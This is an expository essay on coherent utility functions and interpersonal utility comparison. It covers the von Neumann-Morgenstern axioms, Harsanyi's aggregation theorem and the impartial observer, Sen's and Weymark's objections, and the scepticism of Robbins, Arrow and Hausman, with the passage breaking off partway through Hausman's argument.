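# Incoherent utility functions in people and groups, and the interpersonal comparison of utility

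## What a coherent utility function is, and what adding utilities requires

Many proposals for judging which state of the world is best come down to a sum. Take everyone whose interests count, put a number on each outcome from the standpoint of each of them, add the numbers, and pick the outcome with the highest total. In its widest form the sum runs over every conscious being, meaning anything that has experiences, and the quantity to maximise is

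W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

Here uᵢ is the utility function of being i, which assigns numbers to outcomes to represent how that being ranks them. The weight wᵢ is how much the being counts, and the total W is the joint utility. The economist John Harsanyi argued from axioms for a weighted sum of this kind.

The formula requires someone to specify which beings are counted, from 1 to n. Each being needs a utility function u, so its preferences must be consistent enough for numbers to represent them. The numbers must also share a unit, because adding them without one is like adding 3 metres to 5 feet and getting 8.

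Even listing the agents whose utilities are to be added takes a surprising amount of work, as Oesterheld (2015) found in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*. He wanted an ethics precise enough for a machine to follow, and he objected that earlier formal versions of utilitarianism treat agents as if they stood outside the physical world with their goals already attached. In a cellular automaton, a toy universe of cells that change state by fixed rules, nothing identifies which structures are agents. So he counts every structure at every moment instead of listing agents. For each structure, he uses Bayes' theorem to estimate how probable each possible utility function is as an account of its goal, then adds up the probability-weighted results. Structures with no goals should come out as indifferent to everything, and so make no difference to the sum. He leaves the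 unit of utility open, but points out that u and 2u represent the same preferences even though 2u carries more weight in a sum.

### The four axioms and the theorem

The standard account of when a being has a utility function comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. They start from preferences and derive the numbers, and the preferences range over lotteries as well as sure outcomes. Write A ≼ B for "the agent likes B at least as much as A", A ~ B for indifference, and {pA, (1−p)B} for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The axioms are these:

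- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options. For any A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A (or both, which is indifference).
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: the right odds can always offset a bad prize with a good one. If A ≼ B ≼ C, then some probability p makes {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B.
- Independence: mixing the same third thing into two options leaves their order alone. For any C and any p above 0, A ≼ B exactly when {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C}.

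Preferences are coherent if they satisfy all four axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u on the outcomes such that ranking the lotteries by expected utility gives the agent's own ranking. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its prizes, each multiplied by the prize's probability.

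The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays to show how preferences determine numerical utilities. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Amsterdam gets utility 0 and Cardiff gets 1. Suppose the person is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4. Continuity guarantees that some chance of Cardiff makes the person indifferent. Independence lets Bangkok keep the same utility in every more complicated lottery that has it as a prize.

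The values 0 for Amsterdam and 1 for Cardiff were arbitrary. Starting with 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff would have put Bangkok at 4, which gives the function u′ = 4u + 1. In general, any u′ = a·u + b with a above 0 represents the same preferences as u, because its expected value is a times the expected value of u, plus b, which leaves the order of the lotteries unchanged. Other changes do alter the order. Squaring the original holiday numbers, for example, lowers Bangkok to 9/16 while the lottery stays at 3/4, so the function no longer matches the person's indifference. The preferences determine the ratio between gaps, so Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on any scale that fits. The zero and the size of the unit can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

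### Rescaling, units and levels

The freedom to choose a and b is harmless when one person decides alone, but not when utilities are added. The essay *Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* illustrates this with two people and three outcomes. One person has the function u and the other has v. The table shows v both in its original form and multiplied by 1,000.

| Outcome | u | v | u + v | 1000v | u + 1000v |
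|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2000 | 2001 |
| Z | 3 | 1 | **4** | 1000 | 1003 |

Z has the highest total if we use v (4 against Y's 3), but Y has the highest if we use 1000v, even though v and 1000v represent the same person's preferences over every possible lottery. If we multiply v by k, Y totals 1 + 2k and Z totals 3 + k, so Y has the higher total whenever k is greater than 2. Neither person's preferences determine which k is right. A rule such as giving everyone's worst outcome 0 and best outcome 1 would fix k, but it needs a justification beyond those preferences.

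The weights in the formula don't solve this problem either. Doubling uᵢ has the same effect on W as doubling wᵢ, so "everyone counts equally" has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units of each person's utility.

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define comparability as sharing a unit of measurement. They start from a 1957 remark by the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that there seems to be no "outside thing" that both people could measure. Such a thing does exist in the simple case where t extra units of some good always raise each person's utility by exactly t, however much of anything that person already has. A utility difference of t then means the same thing for everyone, namely the value of t units of that good. Caradonna and Raines extend the idea to abstract "virtual" goods. They don't claim that such a unit measures what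 people feel, and they add that when several common units fit the same set of preferences, the resulting sums will generally rank outcomes differently.

Ranking outcomes by total utility requires comparing units of utility between people, but not levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines both kinds of comparison. A level comparison is a judgment such as that Ann is at least as well off in outcome x as Bob is in outcome y. A unit comparison is a judgment about gains and losses, such as that a move from y to x benefits Ann twice as much as Bob. Suppose we may multiply everyone's utility function uᵢ by the same positive factor a and add a different constant bᵢ for each person. Level comparisons between people then become meaningless, because the choice of constants can change whether Ann's number is higher than Bob's. But each outcome's new total is a times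 its old total plus the sum of the bᵢ, which is the same for every outcome, so the ranking doesn't change.

Maximin, by contrast, requires comparing people's utility levels, because it picks the outcome whose worst-off person is best off. In the table above, adding 5 to every value of v makes Z the maximin choice, and subtracting 5 makes Y the maximin choice. Z has the highest u + v with or without these changes.

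When the set of beings can change, comparing total utilities requires a meaningful zero as well as a common unit. Adding 1 to everyone's utility function raises the total by 10 in a world of ten beings and by 20 in a world of twenty, which can change which world has the higher total. A sum over all conscious beings has this problem whenever a choice affects who gets born.

### Preference and experience

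The utilities in the theorem don't measure how good a life feels, though phrases like "well off" suggest that they do. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". *Pinpointing Utility*, an essay that quotes the remark, imagines a wizard who can turn someone into a whale for a day. If the whale day is "500 sandwiches better than a normal day", then the person is indifferent between one sandwich for certain and a 1-in-500 chance of being a whale. The 500 isn't an amount of feeling, and it doesn't follow that 500 sandwiches would please the person as much as the whale day.

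Two people can have the same preferences, including over lotteries, even if Cardiff would make one of them extremely happy and is only the least bad option for the other. The theorem therefore assigns them the same family of utility functions.

*Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) distinguishes decision utility from experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a decision, while experienced utility is how pleasant or painful the outcome is, which is what the early utilitarian Jeremy Bentham meant by "utility". The two can differ because people make systematic errors when they evaluate past episodes from memory, and those errors can lead them to prefer a plainly worse option.

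The u in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is decision utility. When each uᵢ comes from the theorem, the formula for W is therefore a slightly odd mix, because we include beings for their experiences but then count their preferences. An animal might feel pain yet rank very few outcomes, and a firm might have well-ordered goals without feeling anything.

### Ways of being incoherent

Preferences can fall short of coherence in several ways, and some leave much more for a sum to work with than others.

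The most destructive of these is the preference cycle. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a buyer judges each pair of cars by whatever difference stands out most. She prefers A to B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its looks. Her preferences violate transitivity, so no assignment of numbers to the cars can represent even their order, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). One could still assign a number to each pair of cars for how strongly one beats the other, but the formula for W can't use such numbers.

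Gaps in preferences do less damage, because a set of utility functions can still represent them. Someone may have no view on whether it is better that two more people learn to read or that two more people live to sixty, which violates completeness. This isn't the same as indifference. If the person were indifferent, a third reader would presumably tip the balance, but with a gap it may not. A utility set is a collection of functions that together represent one agent, who prefers an option only when all of them rank it higher. If one function puts literacy at 2 and long life at 1, and another has them the other way round, the agent has no preference between the two.

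Whether people have gaps in their preferences depends partly on what a preference is. Economists who equate preference with a disposition to choose conclude that preferences are complete, because they assume that people always end up choosing something. Most philosophers treat preference as a judgement about which option is better, and a person can lack such a judgement.

Continuity fails for anyone who would refuse a free $10 if it came with any risk of death, however small. Many people say they would refuse, yet they accept a small risk of death when they cross the road to pick up a $10 bill. The preference still makes sense, but representing it takes an ordered list of numbers instead of a single number. The first number (here, the chance of staying alive) ranks the options, and the second is used only to break ties.

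The French economist Maurice Allais published the famous violation of independence in 1953. In this version, someone draws one ticket from a hat containing a hundred.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people choose L2 over L1 because it makes $2,400 certain, and L3 over L4 because they may well win nothing either way and would rather try for the bigger prize. But within each pair the last column is the same, so by independence it shouldn't affect the choice. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3, and L2 to L4. Preferring L2 to L1 requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.01·u($0) + 0.33·u($2,500), and preferring L3 to L4 requires the reverse.

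A utility function can still describe these choices if the rule for combining utilities with probabilities changes. In a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak published in 2013, $0 is worth the same in every lottery, but a risk function r changes how much a probability counts. A lottery's value is the utility of its worst prize, plus each step up in utility to the next better prize multiplied by r of the chance of getting at least that better prize. If utility equals dollars and r(p) is p to the power 1.2, L1 comes to about 2,398 against 2,400 for L2, and L3 to about 661 against 658 for L4, which is the pattern Allais described. The zero and unit of Buchak's utility function can still be chosen freely, so over sure outcomes it could enter a sum on the same terms as any other utility function. It is much less clear how to handle people's different risk functions when the outcomes are uncertain.

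When choices depend on the menu or the wording, it is harder to identify which axiom they violate. A diner picks fish over steak when those are the only dishes, but steak over fish when snails are also on the menu. A patient accepts an operation described as having a 90% survival rate but refuses it when the doctor mentions a 10% death rate. The four axioms presuppose one ranking of the options, but here each menu or description has its own ranking, and each ranking might be coherent and have its own utility function. One can try to recover a single function by describing the outcomes more finely, so that "fish when snails are on offer" differs from plain fish. The philosopher John Broome has defended this approach, which also works for the Allais choices if winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 counts as a different outcome from winning nothing through ordinary bad luck. But if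 any difference in context may count as a difference in outcome, the axioms no longer rule out any pattern of choice as incoherent.

Preferences can also reverse over time. Before he sails, Ulysses would rather get home than stay with the Sirens, but he knows he will want to stay once he hears them, so he has himself tied to the mast. His preferences may satisfy all four axioms at each moment. Constancy over time is a further requirement, and without it he has a separate utility function for each moment. Giving Ulysses a single term in W requires combining the function he has in harbour with the one he has off the island, and his preferences don't determine a common unit for the two.

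*Interpersonal and intrapersonal utility comparisons* works through the same difficulty for a person who is unsure what she wants. She prefers C to B and B to A, and she thinks C is equally likely to be twice or ten times as far above A as B is. She must choose between B and a lottery with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. If A is set at 0 and B at 1, the lottery has an expected value of 1.2 and B is worth 1, so she should take the lottery. If A is set at 0 and C at 1, the lottery is worth 0.2 and B has an expected value of 0.3, so she should take B. The answers differ only because the unit changed, since her beliefs about her own preferences are the same in both calculations.

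## The case for giving each person one utility function and adding them

Harsanyi's argument starts from people whose preferences have none of these defects. Suppose everyone's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms, and so do those of a planner who ranks outcomes on everyone's behalf. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, needed only one more assumption to show that the planner must add up utilities. This is the Pareto principle, applied to lotteries as well as to sure outcomes. If everyone likes one lottery at least as much as another, the planner must too, and if someone also strictly prefers it, the planner must strictly prefer it. The planner's utility function is then W = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ for some positive weights, give or take a constant. (Harsanyi's original version required only that the planner be indifferent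 whenever everyone is, which leaves open the possibility of zero or negative weights.)

Earlier utilitarians had no argument comparable to Harsanyi's. Jeremy Bentham said to add up everyone's pleasures and pains but didn't explain why adding was the right operation. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) finds that John Stuart Mill, Henry Sidgwick and Richard Hare also took it for granted. Someone could agree that only people's welfare matters and still give extra weight to the worst off, or multiply welfare levels instead of adding them. Harsanyi derived addition from premises that don't mention it. His Pareto premise is also modest for anyone who thinks a planner should serve people and not, in his phrase, "the separate interests of a superindividual state".

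### How the proof works

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with very little mathematics, using an example about dividing fruit between two people. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so we set each person's utility at 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 50% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), so an apple has utility 0.5 for her. Bob is indifferent between a strawberry and a 75% chance of a banana, so a strawberry has utility 0.75 for him. The planner's scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. We want to know where on that scale the planner puts the outcome in which Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry.

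Either of two coin tosses could decide whether Ann and Bob get fruit. In the "together" toss, both win or both lose. In the "apart" toss, exactly one wins.

| | Together: heads | Together: tails | Apart: heads | Apart: tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | apple | coconut | apple | coconut |
| Bob | strawberry | coconut | coconut | strawberry |

Ann has a half chance of an apple and a half chance of a coconut in both tosses. Bob has a half chance of a strawberry and a half chance of a coconut in both. Neither has any reason to prefer one toss to the other, so by Pareto the planner must be indifferent too. Write U(apple, strawberry) for the planner's utility when Ann gets the apple and Bob the strawberry. The "together" toss has expected utility ½U(apple, strawberry), because two coconuts count for 0. The "apart" toss has expected utility ½U(apple, coconut) + ½U(coconut, strawberry). These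 must be equal, so

U(apple, strawberry) = U(apple, coconut) + U(coconut, strawberry)

The value of the whole outcome is now the sum of one part that depends on Ann's fruit and another that depends on Bob's, which is where the plus sign comes from.

We still have to connect each part with that person's own utility. Let w be the planner's utility when Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 50% chance of a banana. If Bob gets a coconut either way, then by Pareto the planner is indifferent too, so U(apple, coconut) = 0.5w. Similarly, let v be the planner's utility when Ann gets a coconut and Bob a banana. Then U(coconut, strawberry) = 0.75v. The outcome we started with therefore has utility 0.5w + 0.75v. The same steps work for any other fruit, so the planner always ranks outcomes by w times Ann's utility plus v times Bob's. When both get bananas, the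 planner's utility is 1, so w + v = 1.

The proof needs Ann and Bob to be coherent because it uses the numbers 0.5 and 0.75, which depend on continuity and independence just as Bangkok's 3/4 did. It relies even more on the planner's coherence. Continuity gives the planner the numbers w and v, and independence makes the planner value each coin toss at the average of its two results.

A critic who cares about equality for its own sake could prefer the "together" toss, since the "apart" toss always leaves one person with a coconut while the other gets something better. Harsanyi's premise rules this preference out, because neither Ann nor Bob has a worse lottery in the "apart" toss. Other critics argue on grounds of fairness that the planner needn't be coherent at all. The proof also assumes that everyone agrees on the odds. The economist Philippe Mongin proved in the 1990s that when people differ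 in both their probabilities and their tastes, a planner can't in general respect Pareto and also maximise expected utility.

Harsanyi also assumed that any fruit for Ann can be paired with any fruit for Bob, though he didn't state this until 1992. Later proofs don't need this assumption, but without it, more than one set of weights may fit the same planner's preferences.

### Where the weights come from

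*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) points out that the theorem proves that weights exist but doesn't determine their values. Suppose two planners are choosing between an apple for Ann with a strawberry for Bob, and a banana for Ann with a coconut for Bob. One planner uses the weights w = 0.5 and v = 0.5, so the apple and strawberry score 0.625 and the banana and coconut score 0.5. The other uses w = 0.7 and v = 0.3, so the apple and strawberry score 0.575 and the banana and coconut score 0.7. The first planner prefers the apple and strawberry and the second prefers the banana and coconut, yet both satisfy every premise of the theorem.

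Multiplying Ann's utilities by w and Bob's by v in advance hides the weights and makes the planner's utility a plain sum. But the philosopher Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, agrees with Harsanyi's critics that this isn't enough to get unweighted utilitarianism. Even if each person's utility correctly measures their well-being, a planner could give one person's well-being more weight than another's.

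In the proof, w comes from the planner's own preferences. It is the probability at which the planner finds a gamble between two bananas (with probability w) and two coconuts (otherwise) as good as giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. Harsanyi argued that a rational and impartial planner must act as if he compared people's utilities, just as a rational person acts as if he assigned probabilities to hypotheses even when the evidence is too thin to settle them.

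Philosophers still disagree about what this implies for comparisons between people. John Broome argued that the theorem assumes such comparisons are possible, Richard Jeffrey argued that they follow from it, and Jacob Nebel argued more recently that the theorem neither assumes nor implies them. The proof supports Nebel, because it works for any w, whether or not w matches some fact about Ann and Bob.

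A principle of impartiality would narrow down the weights. Suppose we can already compare how well off people are, and that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Then Ann at level p and Bob at level q is as good as Ann at q and Bob at p. If f gives Ann's utility at each level of well-being and g gives Bob's, then f(p) + g(q) = f(q) + g(p), and so f(q) − f(p) = g(q) − g(p). A move from p to q adds the same amount to the total whoever makes it. This gives everyone the same scale, but only by assuming from the start that we can compare levels of well-being. Peitler and Schlag avoid that assumption by adding axioms about which information the planner may use, and they end up setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1.

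### The impartial observer

Harsanyi himself supplied the weights with a thought experiment that he first published in 1953. An observer ranks outcomes while facing an equal chance of being each person in them, with that person's circumstances, tastes and other traits. The moral ranking is the one a rational observer would prefer in that position. The essay *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes his claim that social welfare then equals the "arithmetical mean of the utilities of all individuals". He thought this needed no separate postulate of equality, since the observer is already equally likely to be anyone.

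The observer satisfies the four axioms and respects each person's tastes. So if the observer were certain to be Ann, the observer would rank lotteries as Ann does. The observer's utility for being Ann with some piece of fruit must therefore be a rescaled version of Ann's own utility. The observer might, for example, have these preferences:

| | With a coconut | With a banana | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
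| Being Ann | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Being Bob | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

An apple is halfway up Ann's scale, so being Ann with an apple is worth 0.7 to the observer. A strawberry is three quarters of the way up Bob's, so being Bob with a strawberry is worth 0.65. With an equal chance of being either person, the observer values an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob at the average, 0.675. A banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob would average 0.55. The differences in the last column serve as the weights, so moving Bob from a coconut to a banana counts one and a half times as much as doing the same for Ann.

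(The political philosopher John Rawls later made a similar device famous, but he didn't let the people in it use probabilities. He had them choose by maximin.)

Another observer could have differences of 0.6 for Ann and 0.4 for Bob. If the choice between these numbers were just a matter of taste, the thought experiment would only move the problem from the planner to the observer. In his economics dictionary entry *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) explains why he thought there was a right answer.

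If everyone had the same utility function, Ann could find out what a strawberry is worth to Bob by asking what it would be worth to her. Their functions differ, but Harsanyi thought that genes, education and life experience cause the differences. Under what we can call the similarity assumption, people with the same history and constitution would react alike. A single function V(A, R) then gives the utility of every person in every position, where A is the person's resources and R is a full list of the traits that shape their tastes. Ann's utility function differs from Bob's only because she has a different R.

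Comparing Ann and Bob then requires estimating V, a psychological question that someone can get right or wrong. Harsanyi admitted that we know very little about V and often misjudge people whose background is far from our own, but he denied that this makes the comparisons meaningless. He allowed that we may be unable to make some of them. Suppose a group of people claim to get great enjoyment from a very esoteric kind of abstract art. An observer who remains unmoved by it after every effort to understand it may have no way to tell whether they enjoy it as much as they say.

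He also argued against people who accept comparisons of levels but reject comparisons of units. Suppose Ann with an apple is exactly as well off as Bob with a coconut, and Ann with a banana is exactly as well off as Bob with a strawberry. Then Ann gains as much by going from apple to banana, which is 0.5 on her scale, as Bob gains by going from coconut to strawberry, which is 0.75 on his. One unit of Ann's utility therefore equals 1.5 units of Bob's. If both have von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities that measure how well off they are, two comparisons like these are enough to compare every gain of hers with every gain of his.

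The similarity assumption doesn't determine the weights by itself, though. If we double V for everyone who has Bob's traits, the new function predicts the same choices as the old one, since u and 2u represent the same preferences, but it gives Bob twice the weight. The assumption guarantees that people with the same traits make the same choices, but not that everyone would agree on how much better it is to be Ann with a banana than Bob with a coconut. Broome made the related objection in the 1990s that Bob's upbringing may cause him to prefer strawberries without being something he has preferences about.

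Harsanyi could reply that V both predicts choices and measures satisfaction, and he wrote that people differ in their ability to get satisfaction from the same resources. But the theorem's utilities come from choices between lotteries, so he would need a reason to think that those numbers measure satisfaction.

### Whether these utilities measure welfare

Harsanyi's numbers come from people's rankings of lotteries, but welfare might have its own scale, so equal steps in his numbers might not be equal steps in welfare. The economist Amartya Sen raised this objection in the 1970s, and John Weymark developed it in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism* (Weymark 2012, first printed in 1991).

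Suppose everyone's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of their welfare. A planner can give two people 5 units of welfare each, or give one person 10 and the other 0. Total welfare is 10 either way, so a utilitarian would be indifferent. But total utility is √5 + √5, or about 4.47, for the equal split and √10, or about 3.16, for the unequal one, so the planner in Harsanyi's theorem has to choose the equal split. This planner satisfies every premise of the theorem but is a prioritarian, someone who gives more weight to a gain in welfare when it goes to a person who is worse off.

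The square root also describes these people's attitude to risk. Each would rather have 5 units of welfare for certain than toss a coin for 10 or nothing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that even if Sen is right, Harsanyi discovered something important, namely that the planner's attitude to inequality between people has to match people's attitude to risk in their own lives. This surprising result amounts to utilitarianism only if people ought to be neutral about risks to their own welfare.

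Sen thought he could judge the size of welfare gains by introspection, and he saw no reason why those judgments should agree with anyone's choices between gambles. Harsanyi mostly did not address this point in his published replies. He granted that one could use the utilities derived from such choices for every decision and refuse to call them welfare, but he called this a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation".

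Greaves defends Harsanyi better than he defended himself. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't pick out any one scale. People could say that one life went better than another, but "twice as much better" had no settled meaning. Similarly, she says, one box in a warehouse may clearly be bigger than another, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height, twice the area of a face or twice the volume. On this account Harsanyi chose one way of making welfare precise, rather than confusing utility with welfare, and then showed that the good, measured in this way, is a sum.

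This shows that Harsanyi didn't blunder, but not that we have to measure welfare his way. We could instead ask how many years in poor health are as good as one year in good health. Or we could compare exchanges, and put an apple halfway between a coconut and a banana if swapping the coconut for the apple is as good as swapping the apple for the banana. These methods also make assumptions. Counting years, for instance, assumes that extra years don't matter less in a long life. But if one of these methods places the apple somewhere other than where Ann's gambles place it, it can change which outcome we judge to have the most welfare.

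Broome has suggested that where welfare has no quantities of its own, we can use gambles to define them. This amounts to accepting Bernoulli's hypothesis, named after Daniel Bernoulli, that one lottery is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. Broome admits that the hypothesis looks implausible at first, because it implies that an even chance of doubling your welfare or losing it all is just as good as keeping what you have.

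There is an indirect argument for the hypothesis. The theorem and impartiality together imply that everyone should have the same attitude to risk in their own welfare, and neutrality seems the least arbitrary candidate. But that is a fairly weak reason to think neutrality is correct.

In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark conceded that Broome and the philosopher Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he didn't think it settled the normative question.

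The newest reply comes from Caradonna and Raines, who ask which utility functions could share a unit. They prove that for people with expected-utility preferences that differ in enough ways, the only candidates are essentially von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities or logarithms of normalised ones. This excludes most of the other scales a critic could propose, so Harsanyi's choice looks much less arbitrary. But the result doesn't single out his sum. Adding the logarithms ranks outcomes by the product of people's utilities, a rule associated with John Nash, and another option is to scale everyone's utilities to run from 0 to 1.

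How much Sen's objection matters depends on what the sum is for. If the aim is to satisfy preferences, it matters little, because the utilities only need to represent those preferences, and they already do. If the sum over all conscious beings is meant to measure how well their lives go, the argument still needs a premise linking utility to well-being, and Bernoulli's hypothesis is the usual one.

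### When one person's preferences are incoherent

So far Ann and Bob have both been coherent. Now suppose Ann prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a coconut and a coconut to an apple, while Bob gets a strawberry whatever happens. Bob is indifferent between all three outcomes, so by Pareto the planner must share each of Ann's preferences. The planner then has the same preference cycle, which violates transitivity. Giving Ann a smaller weight doesn't help, because the argument doesn't use weights. The planner must either overrule at least one of Ann's preferences or become incoherent. Harsanyi's original, weaker Pareto condition avoids the contradiction, but only because it lets the planner ignore Ann completely.

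A gap in Ann's preferences does less harm. Say she prefers an apple to any lottery with less than a 40% chance of a banana, prefers any lottery with more than a 70% chance to the apple, and has no preference in between. Then no exact chance of a banana is as good to her as an apple. The coin-toss argument still works, since she faces the same lottery in both tosses, so the planner's utility still splits into a part for Ann and a part for Bob. But Pareto only sets bounds on Ann's part. If w and v are both 0.5, an apple for Ann contributes between 0.2 and 0.35 and Bob's strawberry contributes 0.375, so the total is between 0.575 and 0.725.

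That's enough to rank the apple and strawberry above a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, which has utility 0.5, but not to compare them with a 65% chance of two bananas and a 35% chance of two coconuts. A planner with complete preferences has to make up an exact value for Ann's apple that she doesn't have herself. The alternative is to let the planner's preferences have gaps too, as extensions of the theorem to incomplete preferences do.

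The contradiction returns when people violate independence. Ann is again indifferent between an apple and a 50% chance of a banana. If the chances are halved, she must choose between a 50% chance of an apple and a 25% chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. By independence she should still be indifferent, but if she chooses as people do in Allais's example, she prefers the chance of a banana. If Bob gets a coconut throughout, the planner must share both of Ann's attitudes to satisfy Pareto, and so violates independence too.

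We could avoid this problem by applying the Pareto principle only to sure outcomes, a restriction that several philosophers defend for other reasons. The planner could then ignore how Ann ranks lotteries, but we could no longer use the coin-toss comparison to show that utilities should be added.

In 1952 the economist Marcus Fleming published another way to derive a sum, without lotteries, and Harsanyi adopted it in his 1955 paper. It requires at least three people, and its main premise is separability: when two outcomes differ only in how they affect two people, the situation of everyone else makes no difference to which is better. A planner can start with a thin slice of apple for Ann, find the amount of banana for Bob that she considers equally important, and call that one unit. She then finds how much more banana Bob would need for a second gain of the same importance, and so on, and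 does the same with coconut for a third person, Cat. Because of separability, each unit is worth the same however much Cat or anyone else already has, so the planner can rank outcomes by counting units.

This argument requires the planner's and each person's rankings of sure outcomes to be complete, transitive and continuous, but has no axiom about lotteries. Ann's utility can therefore be included in the sum even if she has Allais's preferences, but not if her ranking of sure outcomes has a cycle or a gap. The planner sets the unit by judging how much banana for Bob matters as much as a slice of apple for Ann, so their own preferences still don't determine how much each of them counts. The sum ranks only sure outcomes, so it doesn't give the planner a rule for choosing between risky ones.

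## The case that preferences cannot be compared between people

Fleming's planner, like Harsanyi's, has to judge how much a gain for Ann matters compared with a gain for Bob. Sceptics about interpersonal comparison ask what could make such a judgement correct.

### Robbins and Arrow

In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, the economist Lionel Robbins (1932) argued that the law of diminishing marginal utility does not show that redistributing income from rich to poor raises total utility. The law holds that the more people have of something, the less they value one more unit of it. Most English economists in the early 1930s inferred that an extra pound is worth less to a rich man than to a poor man, so moving pounds from rich to poor raises total utility as long as production doesn't suffer. This argument for redistribution seemed to follow from economics alone.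 Robbins accepted the law but rejected the inference, because the law describes how one person values successive pounds of his own and implies nothing about how his valuations compare with someone else's.

Robbins argued that we can test claims about one person's preferences, but not comparisons of satisfaction between people. If you and I disagree about whether Ann prefers apples to bananas at certain prices, we can ask her, or offer her both and watch what she chooses. But if we disagree about whether Ann gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than Bob gets from £2,000, asking them won't settle it, since each may claim to get more. Examining their bloodstreams would be "a test of blood, not satisfaction", and neither of them can look into the other's mind.

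List (2002), in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?*, quotes the Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons, who remarked that one mind might be a thousand times more susceptible than another. If the difference were the same in all directions, nobody could discover it. It would be like replacing v with 1000v in the earlier example.

Robbins accepted that if a member of a high caste claimed that his people get ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as people of a lower caste, we could call the claim hateful, but we couldn't refute it. We also couldn't prove our own assumption that people in similar circumstances are equally capable of satisfaction. Robbins thought democracies adopt this assumption because it is convenient, or because of their ultimate moral standards.

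Robbins therefore objected only to presenting comparisons as science, not to making them. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1997, first printed in 1938), he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". An article on Mises Wire, a site devoted to Austrian economics, points out that he didn't dismiss comparisons as meaningless in that paper, although people often attribute that view to him.

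Kenneth Arrow went further and built a theory without comparisons. His article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950) describes the search for a definition of the social optimum as "plagued by the difficulties of interpersonal comparisons". Economists had fallen back on a weaker definition, under which a state is optimal if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Arrow agreed with critics that this definition can't guide policy, so he asked what a group could decide if it knew only how each person ranks the options. In the book that followed, he wrote that comparing people's utilities "has no meaning", and he ignored the information about strength of preference that lotteries provide.

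By Arrow's theorem, no rule that meets a few mild conditions can turn such rankings into a group ranking. List points out that one meaningful kind of comparison, whether of levels, of units or with a shared zero, is enough to escape this result. The theorem shows what we lose by giving up comparisons, but it is no evidence that we have to.

### Hausman's argument

Whereas Robbins argued from the limits of observation, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 from what a preference is, so his conclusion would hold even if we could read minds. He was criticizing the theory that a person's welfare consists in the satisfaction of her preferences. On this theory, Ann's preference is satisfied when the world is the way she prefers it to be, whether or not she feels satisfied or even knows about it.

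*The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Weintraub's critical reply from 1996, sets out Hausman's reasoning in three premises. The first is that the only way to compare preferences is the zero-one rule, which gives the bottom of everyone's ranking 0 and the top 1. The second is that this rule is unfair. The third is that a theory of welfare is untenable if it doesn't permit ethically acceptable comparisons between people.

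Hausman spent most of his effort defending the claim about the zero-one rule. Economists say that utility merely represents preference, and he accepted this, taking a utility number to indicate only where an option stands in someone's ranking. To compare how well satisfied Ann and Bob are, we would then have to ask whether Ann's outcome stands higher in her ranking than Bob's does in his.

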